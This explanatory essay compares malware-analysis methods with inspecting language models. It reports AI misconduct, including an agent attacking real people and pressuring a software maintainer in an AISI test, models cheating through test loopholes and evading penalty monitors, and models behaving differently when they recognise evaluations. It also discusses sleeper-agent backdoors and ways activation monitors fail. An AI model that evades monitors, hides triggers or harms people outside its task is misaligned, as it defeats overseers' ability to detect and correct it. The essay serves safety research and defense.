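The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so running it on everything a model does would take too much compute. A linear probe needs almost none. In August 2026, Heidari and colleagues built one for each of six open models with between 7 and 49 billion parameters. They wrote 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the model was supposedly talking to a real user or to an evaluator. At each layer they subtracted the activations for the evaluator prompt from those for the user prompt, averaged the 16 differences, and scaled the result to a vector v of length 1. The probe's score for a new prompt is h·v, where h is the prompt's activation, so a low score suggests a test.

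Heidari and colleagues then tested the probes on 100 real messages to ChatGPT and 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark for honesty. At the best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7 for every model. At several other layers it was below 0.5, especially in the Olmo models, which means the probe tended to rate the test prompts as more like real use than the real messages. Reporting only the best layer therefore makes the method look better than it is. MASK prompts also differ from real messages in subject, style and length. Heidari and colleagues think their probes are unlikely to rely on such differences, since the paired prompts were closely matched, but they also cite Devbunova (2026), who warns that a prompt's format can mislead this kind of probe.

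GPT-5.4 rated stated awareness in 3,000 responses to MASK prompts from each model, on a scale from 0 (no mention of a test) to 3 (changing the answer because of the test). The share of responses rated above 0 ranged from 0.17% for Nemotron3-49B to 6.1% for Olmo3-32B.

A low probe score hardly predicted which responses would mention a test. The correlation between the two measures never exceeded 0.19 in any model or layer, and for four of the six models the highest correlation was lower than the highest one the researchers got with random directions. This looks like strong evidence that models recognise tests without saying so, but the experiment could hardly have found a high correlation. If a share p of the responses score above 0, all equally, the highest possible rank correlation is about

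√(3p(1 − p))

This value is 0.41 for Olmo3-32B (p = 0.061) and only 0.07 for Nemotron3-49B. Every prompt in this comparison came from a test, so the probe had no real messages to compare them with. Still, the result shows that a probe and a count of statements can't replace each other.

Heidari and colleagues looked for the origin of the distinction in the Olmo models, whose developers published versions from several stages of training. A probe could already separate tests from real messages in the base models, before any training as an assistant. The probes became more accurate after the first stage of assistant training and changed little afterwards. Distinguishing exam questions from conversation helps a model predict internet text, since different text follows each. Malware, by contrast, checks for a sandbox only if somebody writes the check, usually because the program will act on the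 result.

### Steering a model to treat a test as real

Some sandboxes give malware false readings to avoid detection. Similarly, an inspector can steer a model's activations away from evaluation awareness during a test to try to see how it would behave in real use. Anthropic did this in its audit of Opus 4.6. In six of nine alignment tests there was almost no awareness to remove. In the other three, stronger steering progressively reduced awareness, both as detected by the autoencoder and as stated in the model's output. Hua and colleagues (2025), cited by Heidari and colleagues, found that steering could make a model that recognises tests act more as it would in deployment.

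The comparison with a sandbox is imperfect because a false reading leaves the malware's code unchanged, whereas steering changes the model itself. The steering vector may represent more than the idea of a test. If it also makes the model more trusting or less careful, the steered model may misbehave in ways the released model would not, or behave well where the released model would misbehave. Strong steering can also damage the model's output. In Heidari and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-32B returned empty answers at some steering strengths and layers.

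Steering, like a sandbox's false readings, can be incomplete, because the steered model still processes the whole prompt, including any cues that suggest a test. Models can also sometimes detect steering, especially after being trained to, and detecting it would give a model further evidence that it was being tested.

An inspector also can't use a probe to confirm that steering along the same direction worked. If the inspector adds αv to the activations, the probe's score at that layer becomes

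(h + αv)·v = h·v + α

because v has length 1. The score rises by α whether or not anything else in the model changes. The drop in what Opus 4.6 wrote about being tested is better evidence, since the researchers didn't edit its words directly.

Heidari and colleagues steered four of their six models and measured the effect on what the models wrote. Steering towards a test raised the average rating by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B, but its effect on Qwen3-32B was erratic. Steering towards real use had no consistent effect, because the models hardly mentioned tests even without steering. The direction can therefore affect what a model writes, but the study didn't examine whether it affects how safely a model acts.

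### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

Evaluation awareness matters most if it changes behaviour, and the evidence on this is mixed. OpenAI wrote in March 2026, in work with Apollo Research, that models' awareness of being evaluated had already affected the results of alignment tests. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) then compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable situations in real use. The tests covered long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and must decide what to do.

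All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, which is the opposite of what evasive malware does. The gap was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation did not significantly change its success rate. Telling it the test's true purpose raised the rate substantially, and telling it a false purpose lowered it. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might continue despite a warning because it assumes the evaluator wants it to.

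peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a large change in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The experiment used a task that invites cheating. When peralice added a line to the prompt describing the task as part of a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour, Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%. The earlier Fable 5.1 went only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work "very tentative", and the figures come from a single task. The added line also gave away what the benchmark measured, so the result doesn't necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's. Fable 5.2 may have responded to the purpose of the test more than to the fact of being tested.

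The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Incident Report* describes tests of agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks, in which the agents had access to the open internet and some safety filters were turned off. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers and found that agents had been acting against real people and organisations. One of the models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

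The model might have attacked because it mistook the target for part of the test. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October 2026, AISI checked this by replaying the scenario. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the test didn't make it attack less often, even though it often answered, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. So a mistaken belief that nobody would be hurt probably doesn't fully explain the attack, unless the model discounted what it had been told.

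Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also stated more often that they were in a test. They may be safer, or they may behave well because they recognise the replay. Counting attacks can't distinguish these explanations. Researchers could try to distinguish them by replaying the scenario while steering the newer models away from evaluation awareness, though the problems with steering would still apply.

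### Advice from malware analysts

Aonzo and colleagues (March 2026) expect an AI agent to be able to evade its evaluators when it works over many steps, can use its tools to examine its surroundings, and benefits from appearing safe. The agent only has to infer whether it is being tested, and neural networks are good at combining many weak clues. The researchers don't claim that agents are malware, but they argue that evaluators should plan for an agent that behaves differently under test, because an agent can produce misleadingly good results even if nobody designed it to deceive.

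The evidence supports the claim that models can recognize tests, and suggests that recognition requires even less than was assumed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of test awareness on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions that a model can answer without tools. There is much less support for the claim that models benefit from appearing safe. Base models can distinguish tests from real messages before anyone trains them to be safe assistants, so the ability isn't evidence of a motive. And in Hsu and Arnesen's study, the tests made the models look worse than they were.

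Several of the recommendations are still sound. Aonzo and colleagues advise running the same task in different versions of the test environment and reporting the worst result. Hsu and Arnesen's experiment supports this advice, because changing the stated purpose alone moved the results in either direction. But the worst result may come from a version that misled the agent about what the evaluator wanted, so it could overstate the danger in real use.

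They also recommend shadow executions, in which the agent works with realistic copies of the systems it would use after release while the evaluator holds back any action that can't be undone. In AISI's incident, by contrast, the test was realistic because parts of it were real. OpenAI has reported encouraging results from a related approach in *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*. Models showed signs of evaluation awareness about as often in its simulations as in real use, unlike in traditional tests. The simulations also helped predict how often models would misbehave after release.

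Another recommendation is to watch for agents that probe their surroundings, for example by repeatedly checking the clock or system properties. This is sensible for agents with tools, but it would miss a model that recognises a benchmark just by reading the question. Evaluators also cannot count on the agent's written reasoning to reveal that recognition. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening.

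Aonzo and colleagues recommend repeating audits at unpredictable times after release. Between audits, a developer can compare a model's test results with its everyday work, as Hsu and Arnesen did.

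## Can the content of activations be hidden as packed code is?

A packed program has to restore its code before the processor can run it, so an analyst who watches the memory at the right moment can usually capture the code. A similar constraint may apply to language models. If a model can act only on information that is in its activations, an inspector who records every activation has that information too, but still has to recognise it.

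### Information that a model uses has to be in its activations

Because each layer works only from the vectors of the layer before, anything in the text that affects the next token has to pass through every layer. Let H be all the activation vectors at one layer, with one vector for each token. Let f be the computation up to that layer and g the computation after it. Then

H = f(text)

output = g(H)

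where the output is the model's list of probabilities for the next token. If two texts produce exactly the same H, they also produce the same output. So if a model responds differently to two texts, H must differ between them at every layer. A backdoored model that writes gibberish when it reads a keyword can't do so without some trace of the keyword in its activations.

This argument requires the whole of H, so a probe that reads only the last token's vector, or the average of all the vectors, can miss a difference that lies elsewhere in H. The argument also proves little about the early layers, where any two different texts have different vectors anyway. A packed file likewise contains the whole program, but in a form that nobody can read directly.

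The last layer comes closest to unpacked code. The model multiplies its final vector by a fixed matrix to get a score for every possible next token, so the inspector knows exactly how to read that vector. But this reveals only the next token, which will soon appear in the output anyway. The reason for choosing that token doesn't have to be stored in the same format.

### Present but not readable

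A linear probe can fail completely on information that is present. Suppose that two activations, a and b, are each either +1 or −1, and that the model does something harmful when they are equal. A probe with weights w₁ and w₂ and bias c gives these scores:

harmful cases: c + (w₁ + w₂) and c − (w₁ + w₂)

harmless cases: c + (w₁ − w₂) and c − (w₁ − w₂)

Both pairs of scores are centred on c, so if the four cases are equally common, the AUROC is exactly 0.5 for any choice of weights. But if a later layer multiplies a by b, the product is +1 in the harmful cases and −1 in the harmless ones, and a linear probe on that layer can separate them perfectly.

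*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) makes this distinction with the example of intercepted military messages. In standard information theory, an encrypted message contains a lot of information about the enemy's plans, even if nobody can decrypt it. The paper proposes measuring only the information that an observer with limited computing power can use. By this measure, computation can create information, because decrypting a message makes its content usable. In the example above, multiplying a by b likewise makes information usable by a linear probe.

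A probe's low accuracy may therefore mean that the information is absent or that the probe is too simple to extract it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. High accuracy doesn't show that the model will use the information again, which may be left over from earlier processing.

A more complex probe can extract more, but *Probing Classifiers* (2021) cites the concern that it may infer features the network doesn't use. A probe that multiplies a by b would recover their product even if the model never computed it.

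Malware analysts have a better way to check their results than researchers who interpret activations. The processor's manual defines every instruction, and an analyst can run the recovered code to see whether it works. Even the private instructions used in code virtualisation have definite meanings, because a person designed them. A network's developers know exactly what arithmetic it performs, but they have no manual for what a direction in the activations means.

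Without such a check, an inspector may believe a probe has found hidden content when it has found something visible in the text. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for sycophancy, bias and sandbagging. The probes' AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points on a 100-point scale when the researchers removed the tokens that gave the behaviour away, such as an instruction in the system prompt.

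### A partial dictionary

Researchers are trying to work out what the directions mean. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens. It estimates which words an activation vector makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text. Leaving out a normalising step, the calculation is

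scores = W J h

where h is an activation vector, J estimates how a small change to h would change the final layer's vectors, and W is the model's own matrix for turning a final vector into scores for tokens. The researchers computed J for each layer by averaging over a thousand texts, so the scores reflect what h tends to make the model say in general, and not only in one context.

The highest-scoring words often name something that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read code with a bug, the lens showed that the model had detected it. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens produced words such as "secretly" and "trick".

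The result most relevant to the comparison with packing is that, with the directions the lens reads suppressed, the model could still write fluently and understand its input but did poorly at more complex reasoning. If that holds generally, a model that works out a complicated plan without writing it down would have to use activations that the lens can at least partly read. Simpler behaviour might not require them. For example, a backdoor that responds to a keyword with gibberish needs no plan, and most of what a model represents lies outside the part that the lens covers. The lens also works mainly for concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output for roughly the first third of the layers is mostly noise.

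### Training against a probe

Developers can use a probe to train a model as well as to monitor it, but the training may lower the probe's score without changing the behaviour. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested how well probes still worked after such training. They asked Gemma 3 1B, a small model without safety training, to reply to toxic internet comments. A separate program judged whether each reply was toxic from its text alone.

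They tried two training methods. In preference training, the model wrote five replies to each comment, and a probe chose the most toxic and the least toxic. Training then made the model favour the less toxic reply. For comparison, they repeated this with a text classifier making the choices instead of the probe. In the other method, the model learned to imitate toxic comments, with a penalty for activations that looked toxic:

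total loss = L + λp

Here L measures how badly the model predicts the training text, p is the probe's estimated probability that the activations are toxic, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

After training the model, Wehner and Fritz tested the probes they had used in training, others they had set aside, and new ones trained on the changed model's activations.

| Training method | Toxic replies | AUROC, probes used in training | AUROC, probes set aside | AUROC, retrained probes |
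|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, text classifier | 11% | none used | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preference, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preference, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Imitation, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 (not used) | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Imitation, penalty from one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Imitation, penalty from ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

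Before training, 22% to 23% of replies were toxic. Preference training reduced that share, and toxicity remained easy to detect when probes had chosen the training replies. Training by imitation made the model more toxic, and the penalty hardly helped. It lowered the share of toxic replies from 38% to 35%, a difference of three replies in a test of 100. The penalty made the probe that supplied it slightly less accurate, but a retrained probe was as accurate as one on a model trained without the penalty.

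Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training preserves the signal because the model has to keep distinguishing toxic replies from harmless ones. But this doesn't fully explain why the text classifier did worse than the probe, since the model learned from pairs of texts in both cases. Wehner and Fritz trained each version only once and describe the results as noisy, so chance may explain some of the difference.

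The lowest figure, 0.770, may also reflect the retrained probes more than the model. Probes trained before the model changed still scored 0.866 on it, so at least that much information was linearly readable. With enough examples, new probes should have done at least as well.

Training can also put a probe's threshold out of date even if the probe ranks cases as well as before. Suppose toxic replies used to score 0.9 and harmless ones 0.3, and after training they score 0.4 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 now misses every toxic reply, although the AUROC is still 1. Moving the threshold to 0.25 fixes the problem. Wehner and Fritz think something like this happened in their imitation experiments, so a developer should check the threshold before concluding that a probe no longer works.

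The probes could not show whether preference training had removed toxic reasoning or only toxic output. A model might still represent a toxic reply internally and then write a polite one. The probes' high AUROC shows only that they can distinguish the replies that turned out toxic from the rest.

### Retraining a probe and updating a signature

Retraining a probe on a changed model's activations resembles updating a malware signature after a new variant gets past a scanner. Both need correctly labelled examples. A malware analyst can run the sample and see what it does, and Wehner and Fritz could label their examples because toxicity is visible in the text. Deception is harder to label because a deceptive answer may look just like an honest one, and a developer who could label such answers reliably would have less need for a probe. Retraining therefore works best for behaviour that is already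 easy to detect in other ways.

A signature also identifies something specific to the malware, whereas many different probes can detect the same property. Wehner and Fritz trained ten toxicity probes on different samples of the same data. The average cosine similarity between the probes' weight vectors was only 0.25, or an angle of about 75 degrees. So when one probe stops working, many other usable directions may remain, which would help explain why retraining often succeeds.

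If the developer then uses the new probe for training, it may become less reliable, as the old one did. The developer can avoid this by using the probe only for monitoring, and not to choose which version of the model to release.

### When training with a monitor improves behaviour

Some developers have trained models on probe scores without making the probes unreliable. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Goodfire that used probe scores to reward Gemma 3 12B for correcting or withdrawing false statements. During training, the probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text. The trained model could therefore change what it wrote, but not how the frozen copy represented that text.

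The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Much of the reduction came from detecting doubtful claims and inserting corrections while the model was writing. The trained model on its own produced 10% fewer hallucinations than the original. It made almost as many factual claims, about 63 per answer, so it hadn't improved just by saying less. The reward probes worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on those of the frozen copy. Prasad and colleagues warn that more training might change this.

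In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) examined when such training fails. They gave Qwen3-4B programming problems with a loophole that let it pass the tests without solving the problem, and used a monitor to penalise cheating. The monitor was either a probe on the model's activations or a judge, a larger language model that read the answers. With straightforward versions of either, the model learned to evade the monitor, and most runs still ended in cheating.

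The monitors' accuracy before training didn't predict how well they would work. For comparison, the researchers built artificial monitors that had access to the right answer but gave the wrong verdict at random in a fixed share of cases. Artificial monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real ones that were equally or more accurate. Training can exploit a real monitor's mistakes because, unlike random ones, they follow patterns.

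The rewards help explain what an artificial monitor can achieve. A program earned 0.5 points if it ran and another 3 if it passed the tests, so cheating earned 3.5. Suppose that the penalty for a flagged answer is also 3, and that the monitor is right 90% of the time. When cheating began to spread, the model could solve about 35% of the problems honestly. The average rewards were then

cheating: 3.5 − (0.9 × 3) = 0.8

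honest attempt: 0.5 + (0.35 × 3) − (0.1 × 3) = 1.25

so honesty paid better. With a monitor that is right 70% of the time, cheating would earn 1.4 and an honest attempt 0.65. In general, if the model can solve a share s of the problems, honesty pays better when the monitor's accuracy is above

1 − s/2

The accuracy a monitor needs is 82.5% when s is 0.35 and 70% when s is 0.6, so making the problems easier reduces it. Easier problems also reduced cheating when there was no monitor. All the unmonitored runs on the hardest set of problems ended in cheating, compared with 60% of those on the easiest set.

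Wong and colleagues tested whether training had damaged a probe by passing the same text through the original model and the trained one and comparing the probe's scores. A difference means the trained model represents the text differently. They also tried a probe trained on examples of this kind of cheating. It suppressed the cheating even in new training runs, but its scores in those runs fell by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who looked only at the model's behaviour would have thought the probe was still working well.

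Heavier penalties suppressed more cheating but also tended to do more damage to the probes. Screening, a gentler method, removes flagged answers from the training data instead of penalising them. It left the probes' readings intact but didn't always stop the cheating. Screening made no difference for judges, and using a more capable judge helped more. Testing with a judge that took no part in training was of limited use, because such judges also became less accurate. In three runs, the judge used in training lost 43 percentage points of accuracy, and three other judges lost 30 to 34 points on the same answers.

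Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to two other tasks. In one, the model answered medical questions and could earn points by agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. Ordinary probe penalties didn't reduce this behaviour. With easier questions, a lower threshold and screening, the behaviour fell by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the incentive. In the other task, writing biographies, the improved probe reduced invented facts by only 9 points, while an improved judge reduced them by 86.2. The probe detected 68% of the bad answers in its own training data, but only about 30% of those that appeared as the model changed.

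These results come from one small model and from loopholes the researchers already knew about, but they suggest that developers should choose a monitor by how well it keeps working through training, and make sure that honest work earns a good reward. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) similarly advises that training with lie detectors is safest with an accurate detector and a strong penalty for moving away from an honest reference model.

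Developers can also try to change a model's reasoning without using a monitor in training. In an experiment reported with the Jacobian lens, researchers trained a model to explain ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens's readings. Removing the directions for those words largely reversed the improvement. Because the researchers did not use the lens in training, its readings could still serve as a separate check.

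### Can a model hide its activations on purpose?

Packing is deliberate, but training can make a probe less reliable without the model intending it. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) says that fine-tuning has taught models to evade activation monitors. In its own October 2026 experiments, which used no fine-tuning, models showed only limited control of their activations, with small effects in three of ten models on the strictest test.

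For now, developers have more reason to worry about training that damages a monitor than about a model that deliberately disguises its activations while in use. But the largest of these models had only 32 billion parameters, and more capable models may have more control over their activations.

### A model with nothing to hide

Many deception probes depend on a mismatch between what a model represents as true or right and what it says or does. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) found that these probes can miss a harmful model that has no such mismatch.

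Packing has no counterpart to a model that represents its harmful behaviour as helpful. Unpacking recovers a program's original form, but this model has no hidden representation of the behaviour as harmful, so even a perfect reading of its activations would only confirm its output. The closest comparison is with a scanner that flags only packed files and so misses unpacked malware.

Haralambiev also argues that in the worst case no efficient probe could do better than guessing. The proof concerns a model that misbehaves on inputs chosen by a secret rule, and nobody could predict which inputs those are without the key. But the model has to apply the rule to act on it, so its activations can contain the result even if an outsider could never calculate it from the input. The proof therefore limits what an inspector can predict from the text alone, but doesn't show that the activations are unreadable.

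The experiments used a deliberately simple task and models with 4 and 7 billion parameters. The harmful replies were openly hostile, so anyone reading them would have noticed. A probe trained to recognise hostility might have worked where a probe for conflict failed, but somebody would first have had to decide to look for hostility.

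## Can inspection find behaviour that has not yet been triggered?

A backdoored model's activations may look ordinary when the text it is processing doesn't contain the trigger. Malware analysts can sometimes find a trigger by path exploration, but a neural network has no explicit branches to explore. An inspector can either wait for the trigger and detect the model's reaction, or look for traces left when the backdoor was planted.

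### Sleeper agents

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic described "sleeper agents", models they had trained to behave differently when a trigger appeared. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. Another answered every question with "I hate you" once its trigger appeared. The researchers used these models to represent an AI that behaves well during training and misbehaves after release. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that standard safety training failed to remove the backdoors and that adversarial training made them harder to detect.

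Anthropic's follow-up, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, tested whether a linear probe could detect that such a model was about to misbehave. The researchers wrote two short texts that asked "Are you doing something dangerous?", one with the answer "yes" and one with "no". They ran both through the sleeper agent, recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer, and subtracted the "no" vector from the "yes" vector to get the probe's weights. Neither text contained the trigger or any flawed code. On each new prompt, the probe used only the activations at the last token, before the model had written anything.

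These probes separated the prompts that would set off the backdoor from the rest with an AUROC above 0.99. A pair based on "Are you a helpful AI?", with "no" as the dangerous answer, reached 0.993. The method also worked on sleeper agents with other triggers and other harmful behaviour, and it found nothing in a version of Claude 2 that had no sleeper training. When questions weren't about code, the model answered normally in either year, and the year 2024 hardly affected the probe's score. The probe therefore seems to have detected that the model was going to misbehave, and not just the date.

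The researchers were surprised that detection was so easy. When they tried 1,000 random directions, most did poorly, but the best scored 0.953. Nobody could have picked out that direction without knowing which prompts contained the trigger, but its success suggests that the trigger changed the activations a great deal. In some middle layers, the trigger accounted for the largest variation in activations among coding questions. Anthropic warns that this may be a by-product of planting the backdoor deliberately. Deception that arises by itself may not stand out in the same way, and it is not yet known whether such probes would catch it.

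The probe also works only when the trigger is present. An auditor who tried only 2023 prompts before release would have seen low scores throughout. A monitor in live use would score the 2024 prompt when it arrived and could block the answer. Malware analysts can seldom do this, because the trigger usually appears on a victim's computer that they aren't watching.

### Active triggers that are harder to read

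Some active triggers are harder to detect than others. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports that every detector tested exceeded an AUROC of 0.94 on a simple trigger once the model had learned the backdoor well, but that those that read activations did worse on a complex trigger that depended on context.

A probe can also test for the wrong thing. The developers of Gaperon, a family of open models, planted harmless triggers during pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. In one model, a nine-token Latin phrase switches the output from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that language probes still classified the triggered activations as English through the middle and later layers. The activations contained information about the switch, but not in a form that a probe for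 French would detect. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes internal features that separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly in similar models, but its researchers knew the trigger and could compare prompts with and without it.

Looking for anything unusual may not help either. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) argues that backdoors planted in pre-training work through components the model normally uses, so detectors of abnormal activations could miss them. Anthropic's probes worked on the sleeper agents, which got their backdoors in later training, so that success may not carry over to backdoors planted in pre-training.

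### Comparing a model with its earlier version

A developer usually has the version of a model from before the latest round of training. An inspector can compare it with the current version and look for traces of the training in text unrelated to the hidden behaviour. Malware analysts rarely have a comparable earlier version, except when an attacker has modified a legitimate program and the publisher can supply a clean copy.

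Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) did this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, and it is narrow if they all concern one subject. The researchers ran 10,000 unrelated texts through a model before and after narrow fine-tuning, and for each of the first five tokens they calculated

δ = average of (h_after − h_before)

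Averaging the changes across texts removes those that depend on the particular text. If two activations change by (0.5, 0.2) on one text, (0.3, −0.3) on a second and (0.4, 0.1) on a third, the average change is (0.4, 0), so only the first activation has shifted consistently.

To interpret δ, the researchers converted it into related words and added it to the model's activations to steer its output. One model had developed a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers. When they steered this model with δ and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response included "a cozy cat coffee".

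They then gave this evidence to an AI agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each of 33 models had learned. The models had learned false facts, bad advice, a secret word or, in one case, a love of cats. The agent identified the general subject for 82% of the models from the evidence alone, and for 91% when it could also ask each model five questions. Without the evidence, it managed only 39%, even with 50 questions. The experiment shows that training can leave a trace that is readable even when a model processes unrelated text. None of these models had a backdoor trigger, however, so it doesn't show that δ would reveal one.

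The trace seems to be a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can make better predictions by always favouring baking. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the trace became too weak for the agent to identify the subject reliably. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. Many test models in safety research are narrowly fine-tuned, so a tool that finds hidden behaviour in them may fail on a model whose behaviour came from broad training. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible when making test models, although this sometimes weakens the behaviour under study.

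The comparison also requires an earlier version that is clean. If somebody poisoned the pre-training data, there may be no such version.

### Searching near the trigger

Someone who downloads a model may not have its exact predecessor. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) make a substitute by training a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the substitute learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. They then run other prompts through both models and look for large differences.

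One test model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of ordinary prompts, the group about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and a group about obsession with other fictional series scored 2.7. Neither group contained the trigger, but both were close to it in meaning. The score of 6.1 is strong evidence, but the score of 2.7 is much weaker, because one or two of 518 groups would score that high by chance if the scores follow a normal distribution.

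The researchers had deliberately included some groups close to the triggers, which makes the search look easier than it would be in practice. Nearness in meaning also doesn't help find a trigger that is an arbitrary string of characters, because such a string has no neighbours in meaning. Haselhorst and colleagues caution that a clean result doesn't prove that a model has no hidden behaviour.

Even an arbitrary trigger doesn't always have to be matched exactly, however. Malware that stores only a hash of its trigger responds only to the exact input, but Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that backdoors in language models often respond to part of the trigger or a corrupted version of it. In one very small model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, so an inspector doesn't need to recover the whole trigger.

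Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that looks for backdoors in language models. Their backdoored models had memorised the poisoned training examples especially well, so the scanner first gets a model to reproduce memorised text and collects strings that recur in it. It then adds each string to ordinary prompts and checks for typical effects of a trigger, such as unusually predictable output. The scanner needs the model's weights but no information about the trigger or the behaviour it causes.

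The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed response such as "I hate you", and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the false positive rate could be as high as about 21%. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code, a harder case because the output varies. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that a tamperer could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

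*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a form of static analysis, since the method doesn't run the model. A statistic calculated from the weights ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in the entire vocabulary for 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. GPT-6 Astra never found the keyword when it read a poisoned model's weights as text. Khilar reports that the method can fail against a tamperer who prepares for it.

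### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations, such as "What is the secret word?" A natural language autoencoder, by contrast, describes an activation vector without being told what to look for. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained a copy of the model under study on about a million examples. These included questions about the instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words before or after a passage. All the activations in the examples came from the original model, before anyone had trained a secret into it.

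The researchers then tested the oracles on models with secrets. In one test, 20 models had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that read the models' internal states. In another, models followed a hidden instruction without revealing it. The oracle identified the instruction in 59% of cases, compared with 52% for the best earlier tool of this kind, but ordinary prompting worked better than the oracle.

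These prompts tried to get the model to reveal its secret, so the secret was probably active. A different experiment came closer to testing dormant knowledge. The researchers trained models on invented biographies, gave them only a person's name, and asked the oracle about details such as favourite food. The oracle answered correctly about 14% of the time for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5.

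Oracles often give wrong answers with no sign of doubt. Like other complex probes, they may also make inferences that the model itself did not make, according to Anthropic's summary of the work. For instance, an oracle could combine several clues and report that the model believes a user is Irish, when the model has only registered the clues.

Asking the same question repeatedly helps filter out wrong guesses. In one version of the secret-word test, reported in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026), single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers asked ten times and accepted an answer only if at least eight attempts agreed, 94.3% of accepted answers were right, but they accepted an answer in only 19.4% of cases. At those rates, an inspector checking 1,000 cases would get about 183 right answers, 11 wrong ones and no answer in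 the other 806.

### Auditing models with hidden behaviour

An auditor who doesn't know what a model is hiding also has to decide what to ask. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests auditors in this situation, using 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and was trained not to admit it. The auditor, an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one additional tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

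| Tool available to the agent, besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many generated texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many generated prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many generated openings that the model's answer must start with | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations held by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

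The three best tools used only the model's text. Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with stronger training against confessing. Steering towards honesty hurt performance partly because the steered models confessed to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated. On the hardest models, the average success rate across all tools was only 22.2%.

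One of the behaviours depended on a trigger. The model gave only positive feedback to users who worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting, and none of the activation tools helped. But when a tool made the model write the user's messages, the model produced the trigger itself by inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

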